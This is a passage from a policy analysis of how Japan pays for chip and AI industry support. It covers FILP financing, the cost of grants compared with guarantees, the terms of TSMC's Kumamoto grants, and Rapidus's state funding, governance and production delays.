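3. Each year, FILP's investment account transfers ¥2 of its income to the chip and AI account. That account passes it on to the state's debt-repayment account, which pays the investor's interest.
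4. In fiscal 2050, FILP transfers the last ¥100 by the same route, and the investor gets the original money back.

After 20 years, FILP has paid ¥140 for a grant of ¥100. The company has repaid nothing, and the investor's repayment never depended on the company's success. The law allows the chip and AI account to pay FILP back later, but does not require it to.

If IPA buys shares with the ¥100 instead, the investor still gets the same interest and repayment, but the state now owns an asset that could produce income. IPA can pay money from its operations into the chip and AI account, and that money could reimburse FILP. METI defends the use of FILP money partly by arguing that a successful chip industry would give FILP profitable investments in future.

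### What taxpayers stand to lose or gain

A ¥100 grant, a ¥100 share purchase and a ¥100 guarantee add up to ¥300 that the state has committed to a company, but each costs the state a different amount, so the total does not measure cost.

| Support of ¥100 | Cash paid at the start | If the company fails | If the company succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | ¥100 | The ¥100 is gone | The ¥100 is gone, but the state may collect more tax |
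| Shares | ¥100 | The state may lose all ¥100 | The shares may be worth more than ¥100 |
| Subordinated loan | ¥100 | The state gets back only what is left after other lenders | The company repays ¥100 with interest |
| Loan guarantee | None to the company | The state pays up to ¥100 to the bank | The state pays nothing |

The table leaves out the state's own interest costs and understates the cost of guarantees. The government has to put money into an IPA fund that backs them, and the fund shrinks if IPA makes losses. Guarantees also tend to be called in when the state can least afford to pay, because a slump in the chip market could hit several borrowers at once.

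Commissioned research falls between spending and investment, because an agency such as NEDO owns the resulting buildings and machines. Under the 2025 law, IPA can ask the agency for these free of charge and then exchange them for shares in the company that will use them. According to Reuters, the government plans to do this with Rapidus's plant in Hokkaido. This can give the state a return on money it has already spent, but the same support could be counted twice if the research counts towards the ¥6 trillion and the shares later count towards the ¥4 trillion.

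Unlike the other sources, FILP is supposed to invest where it can expect a return. Until now, METI has bought Rapidus shares through the budget. For fiscal 2027 it asked FILP to invest directly, saying that mass production was getting closer and a return was becoming more likely. The change is partly one of form, since FILP seems to have paid for the first share purchase as well. Its fiscal 2025 transfer of ¥143.3 billion exactly equals the total of the items in the account that GX and other energy money did not cover, including ¥100 billion for IPA to invest. But direct investment does commit the state to treating the shares as an asset that should earn money. Whether they do depends on Rapidus's customers and technology.

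### Objections and METI's answers

The argument over whether Japan is spending too much on chips began before the framework existed. In April 2024, the Ministry of Finance's advisory council on fiscal policy discussed figures showing that Japan was spending more on chips, relative to the size of its economy, than the United States or Germany. METI's comparison, from December 2024, includes tax credits. The American credit has no overall limit, so METI estimated it by assuming that the main applicants would get back 25% of their investment. Including the credit raises the American total considerably, but it is fair because a tax credit costs a government money just as a grant does. METI leaves out loans and other financial support in both countries, so the comparison does not cover the framework's ¥4 trillion of such support.

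METI also asked its expert committee whether ¥10 trillion was a reasonable level, and pointed to the ¥50 trillion investment target and other countries' spending. Neither strongly supports the figure, because the government set the ¥50 trillion target itself, and matching other countries' subsidies makes sense only if those subsidies are worth the money.

**Are these the right sources?** A critic could object that METI is spending dividends, carbon charges and money meant for other programmes on one favoured industry. METI gave the committee three answers:

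- Support for next-generation chips should create profitable investments for FILP.
- Chips and AI strengthen companies in every industry, including the smaller businesses that Shoko Chukin was set up to serve.
- More efficient computing reduces energy use, which justifies using GX bonds.

The energy argument is the weakest of these, particularly for the robot model. Training and running a large AI model takes a lot of electricity. The model might save more than it uses by making factories more efficient, but METI's comparison of iPhone chips is not evidence that it would. The argument is stronger for low-power chips, where the saving per calculation is large and easy to measure.

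Support in a special account is harder to find than support in the general budget, but METI says a separate account makes the framework's income and spending easier to follow. METI has a point, since the table of income above would be very difficult to compile if chips and AI were mixed in with other energy spending. The Diet also votes each year on how much the government may borrow for the account and what it may spend the borrowed money on.

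METI also proposed publishing the results of the outside experts' reviews and its own decisions, while protecting trade secrets, and checking afterwards how much investment resulted from the framework. These checks will matter most if a large project falls behind, because METI will then have to choose between ending its support and spending more to protect its earlier investment.

### The change of fiscal target in July 2026

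In July 2026, the Takaichi cabinet changed the government's main fiscal target from the primary balance to debt relative to GDP. The primary balance is the government's revenue excluding new borrowing, minus its spending excluding debt payments. A grant financed by borrowing normally worsens that balance in the year the government pays it out. The government can meet the new target while running a primary deficit every year, as long as the economy grows fast enough relative to the debt.

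This makes the framework a little easier to fit into the government's fiscal plans. Official projections of the primary balance already left out GX spending, because it has its own source of repayment. The new bonds are also small relative to Japan's GDP, which is well over ¥600 trillion. The ¥787.2 billion of bonds in the fiscal 2026 budget equals a little over 0.1% of GDP, and even ¥2.2 trillion of bridging bonds would add only about a third of a percentage point to the debt ratio.

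The cabinet's change of target could have a larger effect on future budget requests. At the end of August 2026, METI requested ¥7.79 trillion in total for fiscal 2027, 48% more than it received in the previous supplementary and initial budgets combined. The request included the roughly ¥1.4 trillion for AI, chips and robots. The Ministry of Finance may still refuse, but the new target removes one of its usual reasons for doing so.

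The framework's tools also count differently toward a debt target. Bonds issued to fund grants or buy shares add to gross debt, although only the shares give the state an asset. A guarantee adds nothing until the state has to pay. A government that wants to keep its debt ratio down therefore has a reason to prefer guarantees, the part of the ¥4 trillion that has hardly begun to appear in the budget.

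The new target does not change the 2025 law, so the government still has to repay the bridging bonds by the end of fiscal 2050, and FILP's contribution is still limited. If chip and AI companies want more than the named sources can provide, the Diet will have to amend the law or find the money elsewhere. Ishiba's promise does not bind his successors.

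## What did TSMC receive for Kumamoto, and on what terms?

METI has approved grants of up to ¥476 billion for TSMC's first chip plant in Kumamoto and up to ¥732 billion for the second, a total of ¥1.208 trillion. It approved both before the framework existed, so this money does not count towards the ¥10 trillion. TSMC cannot have received the full amount by the end of fiscal 2025, because NEDO's *特定半導体基金事業* (2026), an overview of the grant scheme, shows payments of only ¥831 billion to TSMC and other chipmakers combined by then.

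The money goes to Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), in which TSMC holds a majority stake. Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and Sony's chip subsidiary hold smaller stakes.

### How the grant scheme works

The scheme is based on amendments to two laws, one promoting 5G networks and the other governing NEDO. The amendments took effect on 1 March 2022. A chipmaker submits a plan to METI, and if the minister certifies it, the company applies to NEDO for the money. NEDO sets a limit for each year and normally pays after checking what the company has spent.

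For logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, METI requires the most closely spaced wires to be no more than 100 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre. According to METI's *特定半導体基金事業について* (2023), the company must also:

- keep producing for at least ten years
- try to raise output when chips are scarce
- invest in its capacity and in research
- protect its technical information

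The grant covers up to half of eligible costs, and METI sets the rate. NEDO's rules for these grants, *特定半導体基金事業費助成金交付規程* (2026), count buildings, machinery, repairs and some supplies as eligible, but not wages or travel. METI's guidance for applicants also excludes land.

METI publishes the cost of the Kumamoto fabs in dollars and the grants in yen, so the state's share depends on the exchange rate. At ¥135 to the dollar, the rate METI used in 2023, the maximum grants equal 41% of the first fab's cost and 44% of the second's eligible cost. At ¥161, they equal 34% and 37%.

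NEDO can cancel all or part of a grant if the company misuses the money, breaks the conditions or reports falsely. The company must then return the money with a surcharge of 10.95% a year, counted from the day NEDO paid it. Returning ¥10 billion after three years would cost about ¥13.3 billion. NEDO charges no surcharge if a disaster or another change in circumstances has removed the need for the project.

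NEDO can also cancel a grant on METI's instructions, after METI withdraws its certification or approves a changed plan. METI then decides how much NEDO should reclaim, so a company that stops production after eight years instead of ten would not automatically lose the whole grant.

JASM had never made such chips, so TSMC had to apply jointly with it, and NEDO can demand repayment from either company. This protects the state well, because JASM's main assets are the subsidised fabs.

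In August 2025, NEDO added a rule that companies must hand over part of their gains if a subsidised project earns a substantial profit. The rule applies only to grants that NEDO first awards after that date, and amending an older grant does not trigger it. The first fab is therefore exempt, and the second probably is too. If Kumamoto is very profitable, the state will benefit mainly through taxes.

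The scheme's main purpose is to secure Japan's chip supply, but TSMC's commitment to supply Japan in a shortage is weak. According to METI's summary of the first fab's plan, JASM will run the plant harder in a shortage. If the government asks for more chips for Japanese customers, TSMC will discuss the request in good faith. Both companies will still honour their existing contracts, so Japan has no guaranteed right to the fab's output.

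JASM may have support beyond the grants. In both plans, it also asked for help with interest payments and for two-step loans, in which a state lender funds a commercial bank's loan to the company.

### The two fabs

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometres (nm). A smaller number generally means faster chips that use less power, but it no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Chipmakers measure a fab's capacity in wafers, the silicon discs they make chips on.

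| | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 17 June 2022 | 24 February 2024 |
| Maximum grant | ¥476 billion | ¥732 billion |
| Planned investment | $8.6 billion | $13.9 billion, of which $12.2 billion is eligible |
| JASM's owners in the plan | TSMC (majority), Sony (under 20%), Denso (over 10%) | TSMC (86.5%), Sony (6.0%), Denso (5.5%), Toyota (2%) |
| Original technology | 22/28 nm and 12/16 nm | 6 nm and 12 nm, plus 40 nm without a grant |
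| Original monthly capacity | 55,000 wafers | 48,000 wafers, or 63,000 with 40 nm |
| Original first shipment | December 2024 | October–December 2027 |
| Technology since October 2026 | 22/28 nm only | 3 nm |
| Monthly capacity since October 2026 | 45,000 wafers | 6,000 wafers in the first phase |

The first fab began shipping chips in December 2024, as planned. It stopped for equipment checks after a strong earthquake hit Kumamoto on 28 July 2026, according to CNA's *熊本地震 經長：台積電JASM一廠暫停進行設備檢查* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reported that it was fully back to normal by 4 August. The fab reduces Japan's dependence on chips from Taiwan, but it is itself exposed to earthquakes.

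Plans for the second fab have changed much more. In September 2025, METI still listed the original technology and a first shipment in late 2027. In February 2026, TSMC announced that it would make 3 nm chips there instead. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, discussed the project at the June shareholders' meeting, and DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026) reported that the company still aimed to start production in 2028.

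METI announced its approval of the new plan on 16 October 2026. According to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), production is now due to start in December 2028, at least a year later than first planned. The first phase has an eighth of the original subsidised capacity. METI attributes the cut to the switch to higher-performance chips, which are much harder to make, so the wafer counts are not directly comparable.

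TSMC intends to expand the fab if the government provides more support, and the final capacity depends on the size of the grant. METI has included the money in its budget request for fiscal 2027. Until the government settles that budget, the original maximum of ¥732 billion is not a reliable figure for what the 3 nm fab will cost the state.

METI also let JASM drop 12/16 nm production, the more advanced half of the original plan, at the first fab. Capacity there falls by 18%. Companies need METI's approval before they reduce capacity or change the type of chip, and the grant rules let METI cut a grant when it approves such a change. Newtalk mentions no cut to the first fab's grant. If METI leaves the maximum at ¥476 billion, the state will have paid the same amount for fewer and less advanced chips than it was promised.

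### Which money predates the framework

METI (2024) had listed six certified plans by March 2024, eight months before Ishiba announced the framework. They include TSMC's two Kumamoto fabs, which account for 73% of the ¥1.664 trillion in maximum grants. The supplementary budgets for fiscal 2021 to 2023 had put ¥1.699 trillion into the scheme, enough to cover the maximum grants for all six plans.

TSMC's ¥1.208 trillion therefore belongs to the roughly ¥4 trillion that Japan budgeted for chips before the framework. The ¥471.4 billion the government added to the scheme in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget counts towards the framework, and probably pays for later plans, such as a seventh one from the American memory-chip maker Micron. Any further grant for the second Kumamoto fab from the fiscal 2027 budget could also count.

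NEDO has budgeted ¥579 billion for the scheme in fiscal 2026, more than twice what it paid in fiscal 2025, and another ¥754 billion over the following three years. Some of the money companies receive while the framework is running will therefore come from decisions that predate it.

### What the fabs have done for Kumamoto

JASM planned to employ about 1,700 people at each fab, including 1,200 hired locally. It expected to bring in the other 500 from Taiwan (300) and Sony (200) for the first fab, and all from Taiwan for the second. It had about 1,500 employees in April 2024, before the first fab began shipping.

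The maximum grants for the two fabs come to about ¥355 million per planned job, which looks expensive if jobs are the only measure. But the state is also paying for a more secure chip supply, and the fabs create work at other companies.

The best-known estimates of the wider economic effect come from Kyushu Financial Group, a regional banking group. It first estimated an effect of ¥4.29 trillion from 2022 to 2031 and about 7,500 jobs. Its later estimates, which METI cited in the June 2025 edition of its chip policy review, were ¥11.2 trillion in sales, ¥5.6 trillion in added regional output and 10,700 jobs.

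Most of that increase comes from the later estimates' broader scope rather than growth in TSMC's effect. They cover Kumamoto's whole electronic-device industry, including Sony and Mitsubishi Electric, as well as the second JASM fab. The ¥11.2 trillion also includes ¥3.7 trillion of investment by related industries and spending on land development. Sales totals count some output more than once, so the ¥5.6 trillion is the better measure of regional benefit.

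*Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that Kyushu's chip production, investment and hiring have risen sharply since TSMC announced its plans, but that local companies have won only a limited share of the spending. JASM promised to try to buy at least half of its indirect materials from a "local supply chain". However, METI's summary of the second fab's plan defines this as suppliers that produce or process goods in Japan, including foreign-owned ones, so JASM could keep the promise without buying anything in Kumamoto.

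METI counted 52 investment projects by small and medium-sized firms across Kyushu between April 2021 and March 2025, worth more than ¥84 billion in total. Local firms mostly sell to materials and equipment makers rather than to chipmakers, so METI and regional groups arrange events where the firms can meet those buyers.

Some of the clearest benefits are in Kikuyo, where the first fab stands. Since April 2025, the town has used higher tax revenue to provide free lunches at its eight primary and lower secondary schools. It also pays ¥4,800 a month per child towards food at nurseries.

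### Wages, land, roads and water

In 2023, JASM offered new university graduates a starting salary of ¥280,000 a month, compared with a national average of about ¥225,000. It offered people with master's degrees ¥320,000, compared with an average of about ¥253,000 for all postgraduates. Kyushu Financial Group expected pay in Kumamoto to rise by ¥380,000 a year per employee. Higher pay is good for workers but makes hiring harder for local businesses that cannot match JASM's salaries.

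JEITA, which represents companies that receive chip subsidies, lists rising land prices in Kumamoto among the achievements of chip policy. Higher prices benefit landowners but may hurt people who rent or want to buy a home.

The fabs also need public infrastructure that the grants do not cover. The government allocated ¥8.1 billion for Kumamoto from the supplementary budgets for fiscal 2023 and 2024: ¥7.0 billion (86%) for roads, ¥0.6 billion for industrial water and ¥0.5 billion for sewers. The large share for roads suggests that traffic was the most urgent problem. The total is less than 1% of the maximum grants, but it excludes spending by the prefecture and the towns.

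The fabs' effect on water is harder to measure, and an estimate of regional output would not include a falling water table. JASM promised to monitor its wastewater to standards at least as strict as the law requires, to test for some substances the law does not regulate, and to publish its measures to protect groundwater. These commitments are useful, but they do not establish how much groundwater the area can spare once both fabs are running.

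### Would the fabs have come anyway?

None of these estimates credibly shows what would have happened without the grants. Kyushu Financial Group adds up activity across an industry that was already large before TSMC arrived. Kyushu's chip production rose 60% from its own earlier level, but this was during a worldwide boom. JEITA puts growth in world chip production at 22% in 2025 alone.

METI's 2023 evaluation used better economic models but does not fill this gap either. Its general equilibrium model also assumed that the grants would lead to new technology and further investment, an assumption that an evaluation should test.

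In the same model, additional tax revenue came to ¥585.5 billion, slightly more than the ¥568.9 billion in maximum grants for the two plants it covered. But METI did not discount this figure for the delay in receiving the money. If the tax arrived evenly over ten years and the interest rate were 2%, it would be worth about ¥526 billion at the start. Adding social insurance contributions raises the undiscounted total to ¥979.3 billion, although those contributions also entitle workers to benefits.

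A more convincing study would compare Kumamoto with similar regions that did not get a subsidised fab, and subtract investment that moved from elsewhere in Japan. It would also need evidence of what TSMC would have accepted. The link between the second fab's final capacity and the size of the grant suggests that public money affects how much TSMC builds, although a company negotiating for a subsidy has a strong incentive to make that link.

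Even if the grants did attract TSMC, other regions may not get the same results. Politicians in South Korea's ruling party have cited Kumamoto as a model for a new chip cluster, much as Ishiba did for the rest of Japan. Wang (2026), in *Seoul seeks Kumamoto's chip playbook, but Japan's model isn't easy to copy*, doubts that South Korea can easily repeat Kumamoto's results.

### How much do the fabs matter for advanced AI?

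The first fab matters very little for AI. Its 22/28 nm chips suit products such as cars, cameras and industrial equipment, and JASM expects mainly Japanese customers. The chips can support AI indirectly, for instance by processing images from a robot's camera, but their technology is far too old for training leading AI models. Of the six plans METI had certified by early 2024, it marks only one, a Micron memory plant in Hiroshima, as also serving generative AI.

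The second fab could matter much more. Newtalk reports that TSMC switched the fab to 3 nm because it expected AI demand to grow, and that it will be the first company to make 3 nm chips in Japan. A TSMC executive in Tokyo linked the new technology to rapidly growing demand for AI computing. According to SETN's *台積電高層：AI需求呈拋物線式成長 熊本二階將導入3奈米*, he also spoke of closer work with Sony on physical AI, so some of the chips may go into robots and other machines rather than data centres.

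Even 6,000 wafers a month could yield a useful number of AI chips. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 very large processors, each about 800 square millimetres. If TSMC used the whole first phase for these, it could make up to 360,000 a month, before subtracting defective ones.

But those processors also need fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC is also strengthening its packaging and chip design work in Japan. Without enough domestic memory and packaging, Japan would still have to send the Kumamoto chips abroad for finishing.

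The switch to 3 nm also changes the second fab's place in METI's plans. In June 2025, METI expected TSMC to handle 6 nm production in Japan and Rapidus to handle 2 nm. TSMC's fab will now be only one generation behind the technology Rapidus is trying to master, and TSMC already has the customers and manufacturing experience that Rapidus still has to build.

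## How is the state paying for Rapidus?

By June 2026, the Japanese state had committed about ¥2.6 trillion to Rapidus, more than twice the maximum grants for TSMC's two Kumamoto fabs. About ¥2.35 trillion of that is for research, and the state used the other ¥250 billion to buy shares. METI plans to spend more on both, guarantee bank loans, and give Rapidus its factory in exchange for further shares. The state has so far paid for almost everything at Rapidus, whereas TSMC pays more than half the cost of its Kumamoto fabs.

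### A new company with borrowed technology

Rapidus is a foundry, a company that makes chips to its customers' designs. Eight Japanese companies founded it in August 2022: Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, SoftBank, NEC, the memory-chip maker Kioxia and MUFG Bank. They invested a total of ¥7.3 billion, according to the Government of Japan (2024), which is small for an industry where one chip factory can cost more than ¥1 trillion.

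The company plans to start making 2 nm chips at Chitose, in Hokkaido, in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). Much of the technology comes from IBM. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to IBM's site in Albany, New York, to work on the manufacturing process, and has since brought many of them back to start up a pilot line at Chitose. Until TSMC came to Kumamoto, no company in Japan made logic chips finer than 40 nm, so Rapidus is trying to skip several generations.

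Rapidus does not expect to match TSMC's volume. Its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, wants to process wafers one at a time instead of in batches, and to win customers by delivering quickly.

### Research commissioned through NEDO

Rapidus receives most of the money through research that NEDO commissions and pays for in full. METI approves a budget for each fiscal year after outside experts review progress.

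The table shows research funding and share purchases together. METI published the ceilings on research funding for the first three years in December 2024. The later figures come mainly from two METI briefings for the expert committee on next-generation chips, *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026) and *第９回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Research (¥ billion) | State share purchases (¥ billion) | Status |
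|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70 | – | Approved |
| 2023 | 260 | – | Approved |
| 2024 | 590 | – | Approved |
| 2025 | 802.5 | 100 | Approved; shares bought by February 2026 |
| 2026 | 631.5 | 150 | Approved; shares bought in June 2026 |
| 2027 | about 300 | 150 | Research planned; share money requested |
| 2028 | not decided | 150 | Under consideration |
| 2029 | not decided | 100 | Under consideration |
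| Total | about 2,654 | 650 | |

METI gives only a rounded total of ¥1.7 trillion for research up to fiscal 2025. Particle.news' *Japan Approves ¥631.5 Billion More for Rapidas* puts all research support through fiscal 2026 at ¥2.354 trillion. Subtracting the ¥1.5515 trillion for the other four years leaves ¥802.5 billion for fiscal 2025. The research figures are ceilings, so Rapidus may have received less.

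Published totals differ only because they cover different dates and types of support. The Nation Thailand's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026) gave a total of ¥2.454 trillion in April, which includes research funding and the first share purchase of ¥100 billion. In June, TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) reported ¥2.6 trillion, which adds the second share purchase. Planned spending for fiscal 2027 would bring the total to about ¥3.05 trillion.

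Of this money, the ¥920 billion for fiscal 2022 to 2024 probably came from budgets that predate the ¥10 trillion framework. If the rest came from the framework, Rapidus accounts for about ¥1.68 trillion, or roughly half, of the ¥3.3 trillion budgeted under it so far.

Of the ¥631.5 billion for fiscal 2026, ¥514.1 billion is for making the circuits on the wafer and ¥117.4 billion for packaging the finished chips. METI's outside reviewers judged progress in both areas good enough to continue.

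### Shares, and the move to FILP

The state buys Rapidus shares through IPA. Reports in October 2026 gave different figures for the next purchases. *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reported ¥400 billion over three years, while *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토* (Kwon, 2026) reported ¥250 billion for 2028 and 2029 only. The lower figure leaves out the ¥150 billion that METI had already requested for fiscal 2027. Either way, the state's shareholding would reach ¥650 billion, of which only ¥250 billion is certain.

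METI paid for the first two purchases from its ordinary chip and AI budget. It turned to FILP for the third because it thought a return was more likely with mass production approaching. Yokoyama (2026), in *〈政府出資は4000億円へ〉国の強力支援を正当化する｢究極の顧客｣､ラピダスが挑む2ナノ半導体量産化という高い山*, describes this as IPA's third purchase, so the money would still pass through the agency.

METI also wanted Rapidus to have more capital before it borrows from banks, according to Reuters. Shareholders lose their money before lenders do, so a loan is safer when the borrower has more equity. Kwon reports that Rapidus needs a certain level of equity to get its loans.

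METI made its request before news broke of serious technical delays. If the most valuable chips arrive later, so will the income that the FILP funding depends on, and the Ministry of Finance will have more reason to question the request.

### Bank loans and the factory

Rapidus expects to invest ¥7 trillion in total. The earlier estimate was about ¥5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Under METI's funding plan, private investors would buy about ¥1 trillion of shares and banks would lend more than ¥2 trillion. Adding the ¥2.65 trillion for research and the state's ¥650 billion of shares brings the total to about ¥6.3 trillion. Sales would have to supply most of the remaining ¥700 billion, unless the state or private investors put in more.

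Yokoyama cites reports that Japan's three largest banks were considering loans of about ¥2 trillion to Rapidus in September 2026. The government intends to guarantee bank loans to the company but has not said what share it will cover. A full guarantee would give the banks little reason to examine Rapidus's prospects carefully, so their willingness to lend would be better evidence of those prospects if the guarantee were partial.

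The state plans to transfer the NEDO-owned Chitose factory to Rapidus in exchange for shares. METI has also asked for relief from the property acquisition tax and other taxes that Rapidus would owe on the transfer. This relief would be a further subsidy, which none of the totals above include.

The ¥650 billion does not include the shares that the state would receive for the factory. Their number will depend on how the government values a plant built for a single user. A high valuation could give the state most of the company, so private shareholders would benefit from a low one. If private investors reach their ¥1 trillion target and the state invests its ¥650 billion at the same share price, the state would own 39% of the shares. If it also received ¥1 trillion of shares for the factory, it would own 62%.

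### What the state can control

METI selected Rapidus for financial support on 21 November 2025, after a review by a seven-person expert subcommittee. Its chair, Ohashi, is from the University of Tokyo, three members are from other universities, and the rest are from an investment firm, a property company and a public research institute. METI's minutes show that the subcommittee questioned Rapidus's plan on 26 October and 2 November, after discussing it at an earlier meeting. It concluded that the plan was reasonable, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025).

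The state has deliberately limited its voting power. Its first ¥100 billion was more than a third of the money shareholders had invested, but carried only 11.5% of the votes because some of the state's shares have no voting rights. Prime Minister Takaichi said this would let Rapidus make business decisions quickly. Private shareholders have more than 80% of the votes in normal times, according to the company's chief financial officer, Atsuko Murakami.

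Two special rights make up for this. The first is a golden share, which lets the state veto important decisions. The second is the right to convert its non-voting shares into voting ones, which would give it at least two-thirds of the votes. IPA holds the shares but needs METI's consent to use these rights. METI's criteria, in force since 17 February 2026, are:

| Right | When METI will consent |
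|---|---|
| Ordinary votes | The vote would help achieve the aims of chip policy |
| Veto through the golden share | The decision would raise economic security concerns or make the aims of chip policy hard to achieve |
| Converting shares to gain control | Rapidus has a serious management problem, and talks are not expected to fix it |

METI recognizes a serious management problem in only three cases: Rapidus is likely to become insolvent even after trying to improve its business, its main executives cannot work for a long period, or there is misconduct such as false accounts, a serious breach of contract or false reports to the government. A late product does not qualify unless it threatens the company's survival.

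The state's main power to respond to technical delays is therefore its control over funding. METI approves research funding one year at a time and says it will decide the details of later support based on Rapidus's technical progress and private fundraising. It can also cancel the company's selection if Rapidus departs from its plan. For fiscal 2026, METI budgeted ¥980 million for outside specialists to examine the company's business, legal position and finances, and to advise on using the state's rights as a shareholder.

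These powers look adequate on paper, but it is unclear whether any minister would use them. Industry Minister Ryosei Akazawa has called Rapidus a national project that "must succeed", which makes a threat to stop funding it hard to believe.

### Progress at Chitose

Rapidus has not yet finished the three remaining tasks that METI named in September 2025: raising money, moving from research to production with better yields, and finding customers.

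| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Construction starts at Chitose |
| December 2024 | A machine for printing the finest circuits arrives from the Dutch company ASML |
| April 2025 | The pilot line starts running |
| July 2025 | Rapidus announces a 2 nm prototype |
| April 2026 | Rapidus opens an analysis centre and a pilot site for packaging |
| Second half of fiscal 2027 | Planned start of standard 2 nm chips |
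| Fiscal 2028 or later | Planned start of high-performance AI chips |
| Fiscal 2031 | Planned share listing |

Tom's Hardware reports that the ASML machine completed its first exposure on 1 April 2025, less than four months after delivery. Rapidus's business plan calls for production to grow from about 6,000 wafers a month to 25,000 in roughly a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*.

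In November 2026, news organisations reported that Rapidus could not yet make working SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor. An advanced chip needs hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, each made of several transistors that have to work together. Rapidus has shown that its individual transistors work, but *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) describes combining them into memory as considerably harder. According to Eastmoney's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter, Rapidus needed stable SRAM production by the summer and is now at least several months behind.

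Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, largely determines whether a foundry can make money. Suppose a wafer costs ¥3 million to process and has room for 60 large AI processors. At a 75% yield, the foundry gets 45 working chips at about ¥67,000 each, but at 30% it gets only 18, at about ¥167,000 each. Rapidus keeps its research details confidential, so outsiders have no yield figure to judge it by. The news agency Jiji reported in November that yield problems would probably push mass production into fiscal 2028.

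Customers need a process design kit, a set of rules and data for designing chips that a particular factory can make. Rapidus planned to issue two in fiscal 2026, one for standard chips in products such as cars and robots and one for high-performance chips in AI data centres. Global Times' *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reported on 4 December that the high-performance kit needs major changes and will be late. Mass production of those chips has been delayed to fiscal 2028 or later, while standard chips are still due in the second half of fiscal 2027.

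A Rapidus executive blamed the delay on growing customer demands (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*). This may be true, but it does not explain the trouble with memory and yield. Starting with simpler chips is normal, and TSMC does it too. Rapidus had planned to launch simpler and high-end chips together, which was probably too ambitious for a company that had never mass-produced anything.

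The delay lets METI and Rapidus say that production will start on time, but the first chips will not be the ones most central to the argument for public support. TSMC began mass-producing 2 nm chips at the end of 2025, so Rapidus's AI chips will be more than two years behind.

### Customers and private money

In April 2025, Koike said that Rapidus was in talks with Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook, according to Reuters' *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*. In early 2026, he said more than 60 companies were in discussions, mostly foreign and mostly interested in AI, high-performance computing or robotics. He expected customers to start making announcements in the second half of 2026. However, talks require little commitment from a customer, and the late design kit affects AI companies most.

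Some of the clearest demand for Rapidus so far comes from projects that METI pays for. METI has commissioned Canon and Fujitsu to design chips with Rapidus in mind as the manufacturer, according to its former bureau chief Satoshi Nohara in an interview by Yamada, Ishizaka and Kurosaki (2026), *異例の任期5年を終えた経産省局長が振り返るラピダス｢諦めるな､腹をくくって量産をやれ｣と激励されたオランダでの一幕*. TrendForce reports that METI is also supporting AI chip development at Fujitsu and IBM Japan, with Rapidus as the likely manufacturer. These projects will give Rapidus useful practice, but subsidised orders are weak evidence that customers would choose Rapidus with their own money.

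Private investment has gone better than METI expected. In February 2026, 32 investors, mainly companies, put in ¥167.6 billion, against a target of ¥130 billion. They invested an average of about ¥5.2 billion each, which a large company can afford to lose. Counting the founders' ¥7.3 billion, private investors have provided about ¥175 billion, which is 17% of the ¥1 trillion target and about one-fifteenth of what the state has committed.

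Yokoyama asks in one heading whether private investment is a kind of protection money. Companies that depend on METI's goodwill may have reasons to invest besides expected profit. Investment by foreign investors without such ties, or bank loans without a guarantee, would be a better test of confidence.

A share listing in fiscal 2031 would let the state recover money by selling some of its holding. Rapidus plans to be generating more cash than it spends by then. Eastmoney reports that the technical delays could also push back the listing.

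### The case for paying

Takaichi and Akazawa argue that Japan needs its own source of advanced chips for AI and robots, because losing access to them would damage the whole economy. The state can veto Rapidus decisions that threaten economic security, which it cannot do with TSMC's Kumamoto fabs. But the veto does not oblige Rapidus to supply Japanese customers first in a shortage, and Rapidus would still rely on IBM's technology and Dutch machines.

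TSMC's planned 3 nm fab in Kumamoto also weakens the argument somewhat. Japan may have advanced production at home even if Rapidus fails, although a foreign company would control it.

Strong demand for AI chips could bring Rapidus customers whom TSMC cannot serve. METI points to reports that customers had already booked all of TSMC's 2 nm capacity for 2026, and to an industry forecast that world chip sales would grow by about 90% that year, to $1.5 trillion. Satoru Oyama, an analyst at the consultancy Grossberg, considers the start of production decisive for Japan's hope of offering the world an alternative to TSMC.

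The shortage may not last until Rapidus is ready. METI's survey of competitors includes reports that TSMC will build three more 2 nm fabs in Taiwan, which could together make 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. Samsung could raise output at its Texas plant to more than 50,000 a month. Either would exceed the 25,000 a month that Rapidus plans. Rapidus therefore needs customers who value fast delivery or a supplier outside Taiwan.

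Japan's share of the world chip market has fallen from about half to less than a tenth. Nohara, who ran chip policy for nearly five years until August 2026, defends Rapidus by arguing that Japan can't move forward without difficult projects of this kind. Some of the benefits don't depend on Rapidus making a profit. Engineers who learned the 2 nm process could take their knowledge to other Japanese companies, and makers of chip equipment and materials gain a nearby factory to work with. A research centre might have provided much of this for less, but it would not have taught anyone to run a fab at high volume.

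### The case against

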